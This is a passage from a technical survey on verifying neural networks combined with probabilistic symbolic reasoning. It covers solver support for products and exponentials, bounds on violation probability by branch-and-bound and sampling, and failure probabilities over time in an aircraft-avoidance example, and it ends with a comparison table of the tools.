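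The improvement depends on the shared variable t. If the solver received only the two ranges, it could combine r = 0.4 with c = 0.2, and even an exact calculation would return 0.52. The hybrid method of Manginas and colleagues has this weakness because it gives Gurobi a separate range for each network output. A single program containing both the network and the circuit would preserve the connection between the outputs, but it would require a larger search.

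In the same example, the probability that a red light, a car or both are present cannot exceed r + c, which is 0.5, whether or not the two are independent. More generally, a solver can bound the probability of any formula by using one variable for the probability of each truth assignment, with linear constraints that make these variables add up to 1 and agree with r and c. The bounds hold for any dependence between the symbols, but n symbols need 2ⁿ variables.

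Envelopes are not always exact. If r = t and c = 1 − t, the probability that both are present is t(1 − t), which is at most 0.25, but the envelopes allow values up to 0.5. The error is never more than a quarter of the product of the two ranges' widths, so narrower ranges reduce the maximum error. Splitting the problem at t = 0.5 lowers the upper bound to 0.25 in both halves, which is the true maximum.

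### Solvers that accept products

Solvers for non-convex quadratic problems automate this splitting. They relax each product, solve the relaxed problem, and divide the ranges further until the remaining error is within a tolerance. A product of three probabilities, such as a(1 − c)(1 − r), needs an intermediate variable w = (1 − c)(1 − r), so that the full product can be written as a·w.

Gurobi can solve such problems, and VenMAS also uses it. The hybrid method in the digit experiment used Gurobi on the circuit's polynomial. The timeouts there show that solving the circuit exactly can take too long, not that solver-based methods cannot verify probabilistic reasoning at all.

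SMT solvers can also go beyond linear arithmetic. Isac and colleagues explain that an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparison. Such statements can describe both arithmetic circuits and ReLU networks, so a complete method is possible even with products, although general procedures for handling products are much slower than linear ones.

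Exponentials are harder to handle. The logician Alfred Tarski asked in the 1950s whether such an algorithm still exists once the exponential function is added, and nobody knows. Isac and colleagues prove that this question is equivalent to asking whether an algorithm can settle every verification query about networks with ReLUs, sigmoids and two related functions. A threshold on a sigmoid at the end of a network avoids the problem because it amounts to a threshold on the logit. This simplification does not work for sigmoids inside the network or for sigmoids whose values the symbolic part multiplies together.

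Isac and colleagues cite a proof that finding a network's largest or smallest output to within a small error is NP-complete, even with sigmoids, which puts it in the same class as exact verification of ReLU networks. The solver dReal, which Xie and colleagues name as a possible solver for NESAL, also allows a small error and accepts exponentials. It can prove that a formula has no solution, but a solution it reports may satisfy only a slightly weakened version of the formula.

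### What a worst-case proof implies about probability

Daggitt and colleagues say the car in their main example operates in a "stochastic environment", but elsewhere they call it non-deterministic. The second term is more accurate, because the specification limits the wind shifts and sensor errors but gives them no probabilities. VenMAS also limits its pilots' accelerations without giving them probabilities.

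A proof that a property holds for all permitted values also shows that it holds with probability 1 under every distribution over those values. For example, if the car stays on the road for every sequence of gusts and sensor errors within the limits, its probability of leaving the road is 0, even if the gusts are skewed, clustered, or dependent on the car's movements.

If errors sometimes exceed the limits, the proof still bounds the failure probability. Suppose the wind respects its limit and the sensor error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.0625 metres. An error above the limit of 0.25 metres is then more than four standard deviations from the mean and has a probability of about 0.000063. The car can leave the road only after at least one such error, so over 100 readings the failure probability is at most

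100 × 0.000063 = 0.0063, or 0.63%.

This holds even if the errors depend on one another. The limit passes 1% after about 158 readings, so the original guarantee, which covered runs of any length, now covers only short ones. The limit may also be far higher than the actual risk, since one large sensor error doesn't necessarily push the car off the road.

The interactive prover can express this calculation, but Vehicle's language and Marabou cannot. In Vehicle's system lemma, any controller with a certain property makes the whole program safe, and "safe" can mean anything the prover's logic can express, such as "fails with a probability below 1%". With that definition, the controller condition would stay linear, and Marabou would check it as before. Daggitt and colleagues mention that the prover Rocq has extensive libraries for measure theory, the mathematical basis of probability, but they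 report no proof of this kind.

The probabilistic meaning of a VenMAS proof depends on which pilot chooses first. If the ownship property holds, the ownship can also stay safe against an intruder that behaves randomly. The intruder property does not guarantee this when both pilots act simultaneously, because the ownship must then choose its move without seeing the intruder's.

### How often a random input violates a property

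An ordinary SMT or MILP query checks whether a violating input exists. To show that a random input violates the property with a probability below 1%, a verifier has to measure the set of violating inputs under a probability distribution over inputs.

A worst-case proof can bound the probability of a violation if it covers a region of known probability. If a region contains 99% of the inputs and a solver proves the property throughout, the probability of a violation is at most 1%. VeriFlow's flow model could supply such regions. Because a proof over only the model's most typical 1% of inputs would leave the rest unchecked, the proof would need to cover the most typical 99% to establish this bound for the flow model's distribution.

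The region may contain a few violations, and a single one makes the proof fail. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) avoids this by computing lower and upper bounds on the probability of a violation and refining them step by step. In the NESAL example, one toy network reports a stop sign when the redness x exceeds 0.6, and the other brakes when x is at least 0.7, so every x between 0.6 and 0.7 violates the property. If x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability of a violation is exactly 10%.

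If the range is divided into 16 equal pieces, a verifier can prove that 13 contain no violations and that one, from 0.625 to 0.6875, contains only violations. The other two are mixed. The probability of a violation is therefore between 1/16 (6.25%) and 3/16 (18.75%), which already disproves the claim that it is below 1%. Halving the mixed pieces and checking again lowers the upper limit to 12.5%.

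An SMT or MILP solver could check each piece with two queries, one for an input that violates the property and one for an input that satisfies it. A loop outside the solver calls it repeatedly and does the counting. This works well with few input variables, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Some such growth is probably unavoidable, because computing the violation probability exactly is at least as hard as model counting. When all assignments to n true-or-false variables are equally likely, that probability is the number of violating assignments divided by 2ⁿ.

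Boetius and colleagues give demographic parity as an application. This fairness rule compares how often two groups receive a favourable decision, so it is a statement about probabilities. NESAL's fairness property instead compares pairs of people who differ only in a sensitive feature. A network can satisfy that property and still favour one group through other features that are more common in that group.

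Sampling avoids the exponential growth but gives a weaker, statistical guarantee. If the violation probability were 1% or more, 299 independent random inputs would all pass with probability at most 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. An engineer who sees no violation among 299 such inputs can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the violation probability is below 1%, whatever the size of the network.

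*Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) combines sampling with verification. The method draws a sample large enough to reach every region above a certain probability, then uses a verifier to check local robustness at each point. The required sample size does not depend on the number of inputs. This gives a probabilistic guarantee for the whole classifier, whereas a local proof covers only the area around one image.

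### Failure probabilities over time as a linear sum

The probability of failure over a run can be easier to express than the probability of failure on a random input. If each step has finitely many random outcomes with known probabilities, the probability of each sequence of outcomes is a constant. The failure probability is then the sum of the constants for the sequences that lead to failure. This sum is linear in the variables that mark those sequences.

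Suppose the ownship always descends. Each second, independently, the intruder descends with a probability of 0.05 and otherwise holds its altitude. The vertical gap x grows by 5 feet if the intruder descends and by 10 if it holds. The gap starts between 84 and 88 feet and has to exceed 100 feet after two seconds. There are four sequences, each with a binary variable that may equal 1 only if the sequence ends unsafely:

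- hold, hold, with probability 0.9025: v₁ = 1 ⇒ x + 20 ≤ 100
- hold, descend, with probability 0.0475: v₂ = 1 ⇒ x + 15 ≤ 100
- descend, hold, with probability 0.0475: v₃ = 1 ⇒ x + 15 ≤ 100
- descend, descend, with probability 0.0025: v₄ = 1 ⇒ x + 10 ≤ 100

The solver maximises 0.9025v₁ + 0.0475v₂ + 0.0475v₃ + 0.0025v₄. At x = 84, every variable except v₁ can equal 1, which gives 0.0975, so the claim that the failure probability is below 1% is false for this range. If the gap starts between 86 and 88 feet, only v₄ can equal 1, so the highest failure probability is 0.25% and the claim is true.

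This is an ordinary MILP and covers a whole range of starting positions. VenMAS already creates a copy of the next state for each action when it encodes "every action", so adding probabilities would mainly mean adding the weights. These could come from Julian and Kochenderfer's probabilities for the pilots' accelerations. But Akintunde and colleagues define no probabilities for actions, and their logic has no formula for "with a probability below 1%".

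The number of sequences limits this approach. If each of the two pilots has two possible random accelerations at each step, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences after five steps, and each needs its own copy of the aircraft's state and the networks. A Markov chain is far smaller because it merges sequences that reach the same state, but two aircraft with continuous positions rarely reach exactly the same state twice. If the random outcomes are continuous, such as a normally distributed gust, the finite sum becomes an integral, which a MILP can only bound by dividing the range of outcomes into pieces.

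### Where the 2025 claim holds

The claim by Manginas and colleagues is right in one important respect. None of the three published tools can prove that the exact probability of a conclusion drawn from several uncertain symbols exceeds 0.5. The obstacles are multiplication and softmax, not the lack of a reasoning engine. Gurobi and some SMT solvers accept products, VNN-LIB 2.0 can express them, and linear envelopes give sound bounds even when neither the solver nor the format supports products.

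Other limits come from SMT and MILP themselves, so changing the specification language would not remove them. A finite set of linear constraints cannot describe a curved boundary exactly, no known algorithm can decide every query that combines products with exponentials, and a single search for a counterexample does not measure how common counterexamples are. These limits also apply to the circuit method, which is not exact and, like the three older tools, cannot prove that the failure rate is at most 1% unless it can rule out every failure.

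In the table, "exact" means exact for ReLU networks over the real numbers, and "circuit method" is the one by Manginas and colleagues.

| Statement | Linear? | NESAL's tool | Vehicle | VenMAS | Circuit method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class scores above another | yes | exact | exact | exact | sound bounds |
| A sigmoid output exceeds a threshold | yes, in the logit | exact | exact | exact | sound bounds |
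| A softmax output exceeds a threshold, three or more classes | no | only with a margin | only with a margin | only with a margin | sound bounds |
| A conclusion from several symbols has a probability above 0.5 | not if probabilities multiply | only by approximation | accepts an approximation, rejects the exact formula | only by approximation | sound bounds |
| A random input violates the property with a probability below 1% | no | only if no input violates it | only if no input violates it | only if no input violates it | only if no input near the image violates it |
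| A run fails with a probability below 1% | yes, for finitely many outcomes with known probabilities | no model of time | only if no permitted run fails, with a prover | only if no permitted run fails within the step limit | no model of time |
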